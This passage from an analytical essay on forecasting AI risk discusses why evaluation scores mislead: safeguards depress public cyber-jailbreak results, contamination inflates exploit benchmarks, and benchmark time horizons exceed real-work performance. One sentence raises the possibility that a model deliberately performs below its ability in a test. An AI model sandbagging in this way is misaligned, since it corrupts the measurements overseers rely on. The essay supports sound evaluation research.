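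The same problem affects outside testers who use the public version of a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone tracking only public versions could see attack scores fall from one model to the next even as the underlying ability rises. For its published results, OpenAI measured Astra's capability using access that ordinary users don't have. Each point on a graph should therefore show which version the tester had and which safeguards were active.

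Contamination raises scores instead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to develop exploits from known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. New tasks like these are the best way to protect a validation from contamination, but 20 is a small sample, and models trained later will need a new set.

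A model might also deliberately perform below its ability in a test, and the recorded outcome would then be too low.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

An indicator could predict future benchmark scores perfectly and still be a poor guide to risk. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. By his account, models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

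Part of this difference comes from how METR times its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. An expert who knows the project may be up to 10 times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If the full tenfold difference applied, the unexplained gap would shrink to a factor of about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google.

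Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. A program scores the tasks, they involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR also wrote in November 2025 that agents solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, so it treated its projections as rough upper bounds on real ability.

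If the gap were constant, a forecaster could estimate the delay it causes and correct for it. If benchmark horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months, and a 3-fold gap to about 6 or 7. Without a correction, the rule would issue many alerts too early to count as correct within six months. Each field needs its own correction, since METR (2026) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

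Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If that continues, no fixed correction will work. But the data cover only a few months at one company, where staff choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder work as models improve, success rates at a given task length will rise more slowly than ability.

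METR's latest results partly support both sides. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

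Another METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a record that people had already refined 78 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. So newer models did improve at real research, but only modestly compared with their benchmark scores.

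METR has suggested a much larger real effect. It estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The index also measures model capability, so its faster rise doesn't show whether benchmark gains carry over to other work.

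The objection is weaker for cyberattacks than for research or office work, because an attacker who can check the result and try again doesn't need 80% reliability. By September 2026, the evidence also went beyond benchmarks, since Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Few tests of network attacks include defenders who respond. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex had a success rate of 53%, no better than the GPT-5.2 models. A forecaster who wants to warn of attacks on defended networks should register two outcomes, one for undefended test networks and one for networks with active monitoring, and measure the lead time to each.
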